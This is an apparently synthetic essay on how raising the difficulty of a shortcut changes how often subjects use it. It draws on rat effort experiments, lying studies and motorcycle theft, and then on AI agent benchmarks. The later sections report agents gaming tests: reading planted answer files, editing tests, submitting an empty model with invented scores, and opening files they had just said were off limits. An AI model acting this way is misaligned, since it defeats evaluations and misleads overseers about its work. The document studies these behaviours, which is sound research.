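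The equation predicts the logarithm of consumption, and zero has no logarithm. *A modified exponential behavioral economic demand model to better describe consumption data* identifies this as the equation's main limitation and examines a version without the logarithm on the left-hand side. The limitation would matter a great deal in a study of restraint, because the levels at which the agent never took the extreme option may be the most informative ones. Anyone who fitted the original equation to uptake curves would have to drop those levels or replace the zeros with a small made-up number.

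Price sensitivity also depends on what else is available, as with the chow. Hursh and Roma call an experiment a closed economy if the animal can get the reward only by working for it there, and an open economy if it also gets some elsewhere. Most older food experiments were open economies, because experimenters fed the animals extra after the session to keep their weight steady. Food consumption fell readily as the price rose in those experiments, but it falls far less readily in closed economies. A steep drop in consumption may therefore mean only that the animal can get food later without working for it.

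### The barrier and the empty arm

None of this shows whether an animal that stops working for a reward that is hard to get could have kept going. The best-known experiments on that question use a T-shaped maze with food at the end of each arm. In Salamone and colleagues' *Anhedonia or Anergia* (1994), one arm held four pellets and the other two. Some rats found both arms open, while others faced a 44-centimetre vertical barrier on the way to the four pellets.

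The researchers then interfered with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many scientists had linked to the pleasure of rewards. They gave some rats haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. In a second experiment, they injected a toxin that depletes dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* (Morita and Kato, 2018) reports that the toxin left 20 to 24% of the normal amount. When both arms were open, neither treatment changed which arm the rats chose, so they could still tell four pellets from two and preferred four. When the barrier was in place, both treatments made them choose the four pellets less often.

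A weak rat would behave the same way, though. To test this, Cousins and colleagues (1996), in *Nucleus-Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Alter Relative Response Allocation*, trained a separate group of rats with four pellets behind the barrier and none in the open arm. After the toxin, these rats chose the barrier only a little less than before, and they recovered by the second week. Rats with two pellets in the open arm kept avoiding the barrier for all three weeks of testing.

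So the depleted rats could climb, and they did when it was the only way to eat. Fatigue doesn't explain the difference either. The rats made 30 choices a day, five days a week, and Cousins and colleagues rule out a fixed limit on how many times a depleted rat could cross. In a mouse study that Salamone, Correa and colleagues describe, haloperidol also had no effect when both arms had a barrier. The drug seems to have made the mice more sensitive to the difference in effort between the two arms, and there was no difference when both had a barrier.

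The rats that could have had two pellets without effort show that animals can largely stop choosing an option they are still able to carry out. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the empty arm is a task that cannot be completed by the permitted route. If the agent then carries out the extreme option at a difficulty level where it otherwise leaves it unused, inability was not the reason. But closing the permitted route also increases what the agent gains by cheating, so this control shows what the agent can do and is weak evidence of what it would normally choose.

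Using a single barrier height tests choice at only two levels of effort. In *Dopamine Modulates Effort-Based Decision Making in Rats*, Bardgett, Depenbrock and colleagues tested more levels by training rats to climb progressively higher barriers for eight pellets instead of two. Blocking either of the two main families of dopamine receptor again made the rats choose the easier arm more often. In another experiment, rats could press a lever once for two pellets or press another 2, 5, 10 or 20 times for four. Because more presses take longer, rats could choose the larger reward less often as the number of presses rose because they disliked waiting, not because they disliked work. The experimenters tested the effects of delay and effort separately and found that a dopamine-blocking drug made rats choose the lever that required more presses less often, whatever the delay.

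The clearest evidence that the height and slope of a curve can change independently comes from two ways of making rats press a lever less. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (Salamone, 1998) compares rats that had to press 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per pellet. Dopamine depletion had no effect when one press was enough, and its effect grew as the requirement rose. Letting the rats eat freely for 24 hours beforehand cut their pressing by about 50 to 60% at every requirement. Full rats wanted food less, whereas depleted rats wanted it as much as before but gave up sooner when it took more presses. An experimenter who tested only 64 presses per pellet would have seen a large drop in both cases and could not have told them apart. Rats also press faster when more presses are required, and Salamone found that the effect of depletion grew in proportion to a schedule's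 normal rate of pressing, so the cause may be the pace of the work as much as the amount.

Most of these researchers take the barrier results to mean that dopamine helps an animal put up with effort. Morita and Kato offer another explanation, in which effort carries no penalty. Their simulated rat learns how much each move in the maze is worth, and dopamine carries the error signal that updates those values. The values also fade by 1% at every time step. The barrier is one more location to pass through before the food. In a healthy rat, learning replaces the value that fades. When dopamine depletion shrinks the updates to a quarter of their size, learning no longer fully replaces it. The arm with the barrier loses more value because value travels back to the junction one location at a time, and that arm has an extra location. Morita and Kato had to add a second assumption to match all the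 results, including the depleted rats' slow starts and later recovery. They assumed that the signal for food actually received grows stronger in the weeks after depletion.

The dispute is unsettled, and it applies beyond dopamine. When subjects choose an option less often as it takes more steps, they may dislike the steps or may remember the payoff less well. Reminding the subject of the payoff just before each choice would help separate these explanations, and this is easy to do with a language model but hard with a rat.

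### Lying

In the experiments on lying, the honest option is often the one that becomes harder. Puntiroli, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *Dishonest Behaviour in Ambiguous Tasks*, showed people a ring of five beads and asked them to pick one and remember it. The computer then marked a target bead with a pattern of tilted lines. Participants counted the clockwise steps from their own bead to the target and reported the number, from 0 to 4. Lower numbers paid more. Nobody could prove any single lie, since only the participant knew which bead they had picked, but honest reports should average 2.

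The researchers made the task ambiguous by putting similar patterns on the other four beads. In the first study, with 447 people, the average report was 1.65 when only the target had a pattern and 1.23 when the patterns were hard to tell apart. In the second, with 585 people, the averages were 1.66 and 1.02. Someone who mistakes the target at random still reports 2 on average, so honest confusion can't explain the drop. More people seem to have settled on a convenient answer when the target took work to find.

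Lying took no effort at any level of ambiguity. Dishonesty rose because honesty took more effort, just as AI agents should use an exploit more often when the permitted route gets longer.

Puntiroli and colleagues also measured effort as the number of seconds a person spent looking for the target. Each extra ten seconds was associated with a report about 0.2 steps higher, which suggests more honesty. But the researchers did not assign search times, so searching longer may not have made people more honest. Conscientious people may both search longer and lie less.

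The third study did randomly assign its 588 participants to different practice before the ambiguous task. One group practised finding the target among similar patterns, and the other did rounds in which only the target had a pattern. The first group then reported 1.06 on average and the second 0.65. Training thus seems to have reduced lying. It also reduced the time people needed, even though individuals who took more time tended to be more honest. Seconds are therefore a flawed measure of effort, because time spent reflects both how hard the task is and how hard the person tries, and these can change in opposite directions. The number of tokens an AI agent uses has the same flaw as a measure of difficulty.

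The benefit of training is also uncertain. In the second study, people with no practice reported 1.02 on the same ambiguous task, almost the same as the trained group in the third study. Good practice may have done little, and the easy rounds may have made people do worse by leading them to expect an easy task. The two studies used different people, but reports in the unambiguous condition were nearly identical (1.66 and 1.62), so the comparison is probably fair.

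Other experiments keep the effort the same and raise the reward for lying. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) had 560 people complete 20 rounds in which they clicked on one of six boxes to reveal a number from one to six and then reported it. Higher reports paid more, and false ones carried no penalty. The pay ran from 10 to 60 cents in one condition, from €1 to €6 in another and from €4 to €24 in the third. The researchers could see every lie because the computer recorded the number each person had found.

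Raising the stakes did not increase lying. People lied about as often for euros as for cents, and much less often when up to €24 was at stake. Earlier studies mostly found similar results. Le Maux and colleagues list Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) among a series of studies in which people who lie only to an experimenter do so about equally often whatever the payoff. In games where the lie misleads another player, people do tend to lie more when the stakes are higher. In one field study, people who found a lost wallet were more likely to return it when it held more money.

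These results make raising the gain a less reliable way to tell a veto from a restraint that a large enough gain can overcome. Many people in these experiments lied for cents, so they had no veto on lying, yet higher stakes did not make them lie more. Le Maux and colleagues explain the pattern with an aversion to lying that grows with the payoff, on top of a fixed moral aversion. Suppose someone sees a three and could report a six, at x euros per point. The lie brings in an extra 3x, but the person receives 6x in total and may worry about how that looks. If the worry outweighs half a euro for every euro received, it grows faster than the extra money, and the lie becomes less attractive as x rises. Le Maux and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy that fits this account, in which higher payoffs did increase lying once people had no reason to fear exposure.

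If an agent's use of the extreme option stays flat as the gain rises, the agent may have a veto against that option, or its reluctance may rise with the stakes. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the extreme option more useful without making it look worse, for instance by raising the value of finishing the task by either route and lowering the chance that the permitted route succeeds.

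### Helmets and motorcycle theft

Criminologists use the term "target hardening" for making a crime more difficult, for example by fitting better locks. West Germany did this by accident when it made motorcycle riders wear helmets. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) studied the law's effect on theft in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*. A thief who came across an unguarded motorcycle now needed a helmet with him, or the police would soon notice him.

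The law required helmets for riders of faster motorcycles from January 1976 and for riders of slower ones from July 1978, but there was no penalty for riding without one until August 1980. Thefts per registered motorcycle did not fall until the fines began, and by 1986 they were below 40% of their 1980 level. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* reports that total thefts fell from roughly 150,000 to 50,000 a year. The timing makes sense if many people ignored the law before there were fines, since a thief without a helmet would not have stood out.

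The smaller number of teenagers by 1986 doesn't explain the fall well, because all other kinds of theft rose by 21% over the same years. Motorcycle thefts also fell outside Germany. In London, they dropped from 5,280 to 3,997 in the year after a helmet law took effect in 1973, and in the Netherlands the share of people reporting such a theft in surveys fell from 10.0% to 6.4%. Natarajan and Clarke (1994) found a reduction in Madras too, in *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India*.

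Anyone who steals motorcycles for a living can easily afford a helmet, so Mayhew and colleagues suppose that the helmet law mainly stopped impulsive thefts by young men who wanted a thrill or a ride home after the last bus. They have no direct evidence of the thieves' motives, but infer from the size of the drop that such thefts may have been the majority. Needing a helmet was a minor obstacle, yet it removed more than half of the thefts, and the people it stopped presumably had the same values in 1986 as in 1980.

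Thieves had to make the effort of fetching a helmet or run a greater risk of being caught riding without one, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the effort or fear of the police deterred them. The same ambiguity arises whenever an experimenter makes a shortcut harder by adding a control that might also detect its use.

The main dispute about target hardening is over displacement, in which blocked offenders turn to another target, place or type of crime. Displacement certainly happens. When Britain required steering locks on new cars, around 1970, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the total number of thefts hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead. A campaign against robbery in the New York subway led to more robbery in the streets.

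Mayhew and colleagues looked for displacement where it seemed most likely, in thefts of cars and bicycles. Car thefts in Germany rose by only about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, close to the earlier trend, while motorcycle thefts fell by 100,000. Bicycle thefts rose at first, but by 1986 they were more than 50,000 below their 1980 level. Changes in insurance and better locks may have hidden some displacement to bicycles. Even so, thefts of other vehicles do not seem to have offset most of the drop in motorcycle thefts.

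They argue that offenders switch when another crime serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk. An old car is nearly as good as a new one to someone who wants to drive off in it. For someone who steals motorcycles for the thrill, a bicycle is no substitute, and a car is harder to break into. In the same way, rats gave up pressing sooner when free chow gave them something similar within reach.

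Coding agents usually have close substitutes for any one exploit. If the expected answer appears in sixty-four files, an agent may stop editing it and instead write a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Use of the first exploit would then fall steeply while the agent cheated as often as before, so the experimenter has to count every forbidden method the agent uses, including those that nobody planted.

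## Experiments that grade the difficulty of a shortcut for AI agents

Few researchers have made a single option harder step by step for AI agents, as Hodos did for rats. In the clearest attempt, Roth and colleagues put the answer to a word game in six places, each harder to reach than the last, and counted how often five models read it.

Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, builds on TextArena, an open-source collection of text-based games. A program called a wrapper passes the agent's moves to the game and gives the agent a simulated file system, with commands for listing folders and for reading, writing, moving, encrypting and decrypting files. Since every action goes through the wrapper, it can compare each one with a list of shortcuts the experimenters planted. In Roth and colleagues' published sample code, a step that cheats returns a flag along with its result. Nobody has to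 read the transcript to judge whether the agent cheated, but the wrapper misses any shortcut the experimenters didn't plant.

Thirteen single-player games can include a file with the solution. Five of them can also have a bug in the game's code, which the agent can read. In Wordle, for example, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word using feedback on earlier guesses, the bug completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In eight two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or add to them. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the shortcut only in Wordle, and only for the solution file.

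### Six places for the answer

| Level | Where the answer is | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the agent's own folder, with the location given in the prompt | Open the file |
| 1 | In the same folder, among decoy files | List the folder, then open the file |
| 2 | One folder down | Look in the right folder |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level | Look in the right folder twice |
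| 4 | In a denser file system, with more decoy files and folders | Search through more material |
| 5 | In an equally dense file system, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder | Find the file and the key, then decrypt |

Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30 times each at every level, for a total of 900 runs. They conclude that making a hack harder reduces how often models use it. They plot the hack rate at each level for Claude, GPT and Gemini and describe it as falling monotonically, meaning it never rises from one level to the next. Qwen and Kimi, which they left out of the graph, each read the file in all 30 runs at level 0 and in none of the 150 runs at the higher levels.

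The conclusion therefore holds for all five models, but for Qwen and Kimi the whole drop comes at the first step, with no further drop across levels 2 to 5. Every model read the file at one or more levels, since Qwen and Kimi started at 100% and the other three must have started above zero for their rates to fall.

The extra work at level 1 can't explain the drop for Qwen and Kimi. The agent only has to list the folder it is already in, which takes one command and doesn't count as a turn in the game. With thirty runs, a model that read the file every time probably has a true rate above 90%, and one that never read it probably has a rate below 10%. To take the rate from 90% to 10%, that one command would have to lower the log-odds by about 4.4, whereas each step lowered them by only 1 in the earlier example about effort.

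Two other things change between levels 0 and 1. At level 1, the prompt no longer mentions the file, so the agent has to come across it. The level 0 prompt may also look like permission to use the answer, because it says where the answer is. Level 0 shows that Qwen and Kimi could read the file and had a use for the word in it, but not what they would do with an answer file they found themselves.

### Signals of permission

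A later experiment shows how much such signals can matter when the shortcut stays equally easy. Roth and colleagues changed only one instruction in the prompt of Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, where the reference solution and the tests are in a folder named "admin". The table shows how often each agent opened or changed those files, as a share of 85 to 89 coding tasks.

| Model | No warning | Warned of a possible vulnerability | Warned of a possible leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
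|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the rate falls from left to right much as it would if opening the folder took more and more steps, even though the work was the same in every column. So if the harder levels of a difficulty experiment also make the file look more private, that change in appearance alone could produce the whole fall.

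Gemini opened the files more often after the vaguest warning than with no warning, possibly because a warning about a vulnerability also suggests that there is one to find. In one of these runs, Gemini considered whether the solution script was an unintended exploit and decided that copying from it was valid problem-solving. An explicit ban can also leave gaps. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's content, but it ran the solution script and reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it.

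Changing how the task is described can have a similar effect, even if the prompt never mentions cheating. In *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a chess test in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt said the game measured how well the agent could beat the best chess algorithms. When they reworded the prompt to refer to "other players" instead, cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with twenty games in each condition. The engine was equally easy to reach under both prompts. Phan and colleagues think the original wording set an impossible task and left agents unsure what was expected of them. The new wording may also have made an honest win seem more likely, which would reduce the gain from cheating.

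### Finding the file

From level 1 to level 4 of the Wordle experiment, the agent mainly has to search harder for the answer file. The share of runs in which it reads the file equals the share in which it finds the file, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it then opens it. Suppose an agent looks inside any given folder in half of its runs and always opens an answer file once it has seen one. It will read a file one folder down in 50% of runs, two folders down in 25% and three folders down in 12.5%. An incapable agent produces the same kind of curve, but this agent can carry out every step. It also isn't avoiding the work of reaching the answer, because it doesn't know an answer is there.

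Phan and colleagues measured how often agents find a shortcut separately from how often they take it. In most of their tasks, a log or other file that the agent is allowed to read contains a clue to the location of a reference answer. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but opening the answer does. On four matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the clues and also acted on a smaller share of those they found, and only the second difference could be a sign of restraint.

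How thoroughly an agent searches may also depend on its effort setting. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, agents retrieved existing reference fixes more often at higher settings.

In the Wordle experiment, the wrapper handles every command that lists a folder, so an experimenter could count the runs in which the agent saw the name of the answer file. Qwen's hack rate of zero at level 1 doesn't show whether it saw the name. If it saw the name in all 30 runs and never opened the file, that would be good evidence of restraint, but if it never listed the folder, the zero is no evidence of restraint.

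The same problem affects the benchmark's main results. Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on the full set of games, with the solution file at level 2 by default. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B never read it in any of the eleven games that had one. Difficulty, rather than restraint, may explain this, since Qwen and Kimi never read the file at level 2 in the Wordle experiment but read it every time at level 0. Qwen also read solution files in 12% of its runs on the full set of games, so it can't have had a firm rule against opening them. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma exploited the planted bugs in 28 to 40% of their runs. Some of those hacks may have been accidents, since a weak model can trigger a bug without understanding it, but the rates don't suggest a general reluctance to take shortcuts.

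### Which levels to compare

Levels 2 and 3 give the cleanest comparison between neighbouring levels. In both, the file is unencrypted and the prompt doesn't mention it, so the agent has about the same evidence on whether it is allowed to read the file. The main difference is that level 3 adds one more folder to look through. It also adds decoys, so even this step changes two things, and it measures how thoroughly the agent searches.

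Levels 4 and 5 are the only adjacent levels that differ mainly in what the agent has to do once it has found the file. The encryption combines the file with a key byte by byte, and anyone who has the key can reverse it. Since the wrapper includes a decryption command, the agent needs little skill beyond finding the key. But people usually encrypt files to keep others from reading them, so a lower rate at level 5 could come from the extra work or from the stronger hint that the file is off limits. An experimenter would also have to decide how to count an agent that opens the scrambled file and stops there, since it has attempted the shortcut without completing it.

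To vary effort alone, an experimenter would have to keep both discovery and permission constant. One way is to encrypt the answer file at every level, so that it always looks equally private, and to give the agent the same index of where the file and all the keys are, so that the file is always equally easy to find. The prompt would contain the same sentence about which files the agent may use. Only the number of layers of encryption would differ, say one, two, four and eight, with one command needed to remove each layer. In a second set of runs, the experimenter would permit the agent to decrypt the file, to measure how often it then gets through all the layers.

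A separate experiment could vary how hard the file is to find by leaving it unencrypted and changing only its folder depth, while keeping the total number of files and folders constant. The prompts in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench already vary almost nothing but permission, though the more specific ones also reveal what there is to find.

### Cheating or curiosity

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a hack is intentional, because an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They deliberately left the rules vague. The prompts for the full benchmark require agents to follow the rules of the game but don't specify what they may do with the file system around it.

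They have two reasons for thinking that the hacks are deliberate. Models that had cheated once in a series of games almost always did so again, and some described what they were doing as cheating or an exploit. The repetition is good evidence that the hacks in later games were deliberate, since by then the agent knew what the file contained. It is weaker evidence that an agent meant to cheat the first time it opened the file, and a single reading is enough for a run to count as a hack.

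The agents' written reasoning is harder to interpret. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the file system for hints, found a file named "game_solution.txt" and immediately guessed the word in it. In another, Gemini decided that using the short-guess bug was against the rules of Wordle, but kept looking for where the game stored the secret word. It seems to have treated using the bug as cheating but finding the stored word as fair.

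Curiosity would also produce a falling curve, because an agent that is only looking around comes across fewer of the files deep in the file system. But curiosity is a poor explanation for successful readings at level 5, where the agent has to find a key and decrypt the file before it can use the answer. A few successful readings at level 5 may therefore be better evidence of intent than many at level 1.

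An experimenter could test whether an agent used the word in the file or only looked at it by putting a wrong word there. If the agent then guesses that word, it probably got it from the file. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* on models they had trained on maths problems with leaked answers. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed.

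An agent's own words sometimes show that it recognized a shortcut as off limits. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein and could find a colleague's submission on the same computer. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file with its next command.

### Taking away access to the tests

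Curiosity is less of a problem in ImpossibleBench because the agent is allowed to read the tests, and only passing them counts as cheating. Zhong and colleagues used two existing coding benchmarks, taking 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from real software projects. They made two versions of each, one with the expected answer changed in one test and one with an added test that contradicts another. The agent can submit up to ten times and gets feedback on the tests it failed.

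By default, the agent can also change the test files, although the instructions forbid it. On the software tasks with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 48% and o3 in 39%. Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only in one condition and hid them in another. Hiding them reduced cheating to nearly zero. Making them read-only also reduced cheating, especially by Opus 4.1, but some remained.

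The models respond differently to read-only tests because they cheat in different ways. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each for more than 14% of their cheating. They edited tests, wrote code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, created objects that count as equal to anything, and wrote functions that change their answer depending on how many times the test has called them.

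These shares give a rough estimate of how much cheating would remain if blocking edits had no other effect. Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, so at most about 10% should remain once it can't edit the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 54%, and its other three methods made up more than 42% of its cheating, so at least about 22% should remain. A higher rate would mean that the agent had switched to another method, as thieves did when steering locks made new cars harder to steal.

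Going from full to read-only access is therefore partly a change in difficulty. An agent that would have edited one line now has to write code that deceives the test, which takes more skill. The change affects the signal of permission less than encryption does, because the instruction not to modify the tests applies either way. But the published rate can't show whether agents stopped trying to modify them. In the read-only condition, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so an agent that still managed to change them would have counted as honest unless it also passed by another method.

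Hiding the tests goes further and removes the option almost entirely, since an agent can't write special code for a test it has never seen. Most of the few programs that still passed seem to have been written to handle unexpected tests in general, which is hardly cheating. We can therefore learn almost nothing about an agent's inclinations from the near-zero rate. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, so it made honest work harder.

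Instructions made as large a difference as access did. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest of four prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. All four prompts forbade changing the tests, but the strictest also told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

Giving agents a formal way to stop had a similar effect on the software tasks. When they could end the run by asking for a human to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Cheating was as easy as before, so GPT-5 and o3 seem to have cheated less because they had an alternative, just as rats pressed a lever less when free chow was available.

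### Less visible leaks and shortcuts learned in training

A rougher comparison comes from two tasks in *BAITBENCH*, where agents build models that predict a number from a table of data. In one, each row has an identifier, and the agent can predict a test row by averaging the answers for the same identifier in the training data. The other has no identifiers, so the agent has to notice that the test rows have near-copies in the training data. The judges counted 82.5% of runs on the first task as reward hacking and 72.5% on the second. Making the leak less visible seems to have deterred few agents, but the less visible leak is also more useful, because copying a near-duplicate gives the exact answer while averaging gives only a close estimate.

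Difficulty can also affect how a model learns to cheat. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, so a shortcut can spread once the model has stumbled on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes how long a model takes to discover a shortcut from how quickly it then comes to rely on it. The researchers added a bonus for one shortcut and varied its size. With a larger bonus, the model discovered the shortcut sooner. But in one setting, the share of answers using the shortcut took about 140 training steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. The researchers attribute this speed mainly to how hard it is for the model to produce the shortcut.

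If a harder shortcut mainly takes longer to learn, more training could flatten the uptake curve. Partway through training, an agent would use an easy shortcut more often than a hard one, but with enough practice it might use both in nearly every run. A steep curve may therefore appear only at one stage of an agent's training.

An experimenter who grades a shortcut's difficulty should also check that the levels differ in effort. A method that Wang and colleagues developed for detecting hidden cheating could help. In one of their setups, the prompt leaked the answer to a maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. They cut off the model's written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. A model that relies on such a leak can give the rewarded answer after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that solves the problem needs nearly all of it. If a harder level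 of a shortcut takes more effort, the model should need more of its reasoning before it can give the rewarded answer.

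## Experiments that add or remove a single barrier

Several experiments compare only two conditions, one with a barrier that makes the extreme option harder and one without it, which gives two points on the uptake curve. If the barrier changed only the difficulty, two points could still help show whether agents leave the option unused because of inability, the effort required or restraint, but the barrier usually changes something else as well.

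### Hardening a test environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman, has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, making a program faster, and rebuilding a dataset from damaged files. Agents do the steps of each task separately or in chains. They can use a command line and Python, and they have 15 minutes per task. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the right answer, and a separate program searches the agent's action log for six kinds of exploit, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative.

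In one task, the agent has to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found the grader's index, and copied the IDs from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its performance. It read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script never opens the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

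Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all released in 2024 or 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits, and four other models used them in less than 1% of runs. The highest rates were 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also ran the tasks with four defences, first one at a time and then all together.

| Defence | What changes for the agent | Exploit rate | Relative fall |
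|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some of the grader's files are next to the task's files | 6.5% | |
| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or a random code has to appear in every intermediate file | 5.2% | 20% |
| Step verification | The agent has to provide evidence that it carried out each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs for the current step | 4.1% | 37% |
| Hardened grading | The agent can't change the grader's files, and badly formed answers fail | 3.8% | 42% |
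| All four | | 0.8% | 88% |

The 6.5% is supposed to be an average over all models and tasks, but the rates listed for the 13 models average about 4.6%, and Thaman doesn't explain the difference. The fall is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

Reduced file access deletes the index that o3 copied from, so it removes the exploit altogether, much as hiding the tests did in ImpossibleBench. That part of the fall from 6.5% to 0.8% is mechanical and isn't evidence about willingness, though the standard reading would take the fall as a sign of inability or of the effort required.

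Leaks of this kind made up about 24% of all exploits, yet reducing file access cut the exploit rate by 37%. The same defence may have hidden the checking scripts that some agents, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read before they forged a result. If so, those agents could still have forged a result, but without knowing what would pass. The defence would then have made forging harder as well as removing the leaked answers, and the 37% drop could reflect both changes.

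Results from hardened grading are ambiguous in another way, because the exploit rate counts attempts and completed exploits together. An agent can still try to edit a protected file, and the log-search program flags such attempts as tampering. A fall in these flagged attempts would be some evidence about willingness, but the combined rate doesn't show it separately.

Randomised outputs come closest to adding work without removing anything. An agent that forges an intermediate file has to find the random code and copy it in. This defence had the smallest effect, lowering the log-odds of an exploit by about 0.24. For the effort-averse agent in the earlier example, each extra step lowered them by 1. Perhaps a little more work hardly deters these agents, though many of the exploits don't involve a forged file and wouldn't have become harder.

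Agents didn't always switch to another exploit when one defence was in place. Each defence leaves other exploits open, and the rate includes all six kinds, so it would have stayed at 6.5% if they had always switched. Some agents may have switched to exploits that the program misses, but this seems limited. Thaman read 50 runs that the program had passed as clean and found no exploits in them.

Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after. If agents had needed the exploits to get right answers, success could have dropped by several points. So either most agents that lost a shortcut solved the task honestly, or their exploits had not been producing right answers. o3 solved the log task honestly once the index was gone. It could therefore do the eight-call version but had taken the two-call version when it was available, which fits either effort avoidance or satisficing.

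The experiment is least informative about the models that look most restrained. Two of them used no exploits to begin with, and four used too few for any drop to be visible. Nearly all of the overall drop must come from the other seven models.

### Removing a tool's parameters

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a barrier in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*. They adapted a task from Sehwag and colleagues that gives an agent a safe tool and a harmful one. In their version, the agent has a simulated job in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and can do it with a normal tool or a risky one. The prompt forbids harmful actions and warns about the consequences of the risky tool, but doesn't ban that tool by name. Calling the risky tool has no real effect and ends the run.

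In the original benchmark, the harmful tool needs no parameters, which are the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as an email's recipient. Qi and colleagues gave their risky tool required parameters, then removed them in a matched set of runs. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the DeepSeek, GLM, MiMo and Qwen families. Each model had 40 to 54 matched pairs of runs in each field, and in every run the normal tool had permanently failed.

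If the parameters had been holding the models back, removing them should have increased use of the risky tool. In biology, five models used it more and two showed no change. In chemistry, four used it more, two showed no change and one used it less. In cybersecurity, only one used it more, one showed no change and five used it less.

Counts of rises and falls are weak evidence with so few runs. In 14 comparisons elsewhere in the study, two conditions turned out to show the models identical content, yet out-of-bounds behaviour rose in seven and fell in five. The 95% confidence intervals are more useful. They included zero in all 14 of those comparisons, but excluded it for three of the rises in biology and chemistry and four of the falls in cybersecurity. Four falls of that kind among seven models would be very unlikely by chance alone.

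The rises in biology and chemistry suggest that the parameters stopped some models from using the risky tool, either because they couldn't supply valid values or because doing so took too much effort. Inability would lower the measured rate directly, because Qi and colleagues count a call only if its parameters are valid. A call with a wrong value is left out, but the same call would count once the tool takes no parameters. Counting the invalid calls as well would give an attempt rate and show how much of the rise comes from such calls.

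Three of the seven models never used the risky chemistry tool in 102 runs each while it required parameters. Only two models showed no change when the parameters were removed, so at least one of those three must have started using the tool. That model's earlier non-use was not restraint, though the runs with parameters alone would have made it look that way.

### Why an easier option might lose users

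Qi and colleagues argue that if filling in the parameters had been the limiting step, removing them would have raised use of the tool in every field. Since use fell in cybersecurity, they conclude that something else limited it there. This is reasonable, but three of the seven models already used the cybersecurity tool in most runs with the parameters in place (GLM-5.2 in 92, GLM-5.3 in 84 and MiMo in 98 of about 102). The parameters were not much of a barrier for these models, and making the tool easier to use could hardly have increased their use of it.

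A ceiling can't explain the fall, because it can only hide a rise. The fall more likely happened because removing the parameters changed how the tool looked. Before an agent calls a tool, it sees the tool's name, description and parameters, and any of these can affect its choice. Sehwag and colleagues found that the score of OpenAI's o4-mini for choosing harmful tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the tools had harmless-sounding names, even though what the tools did and the warnings about them stayed the same.

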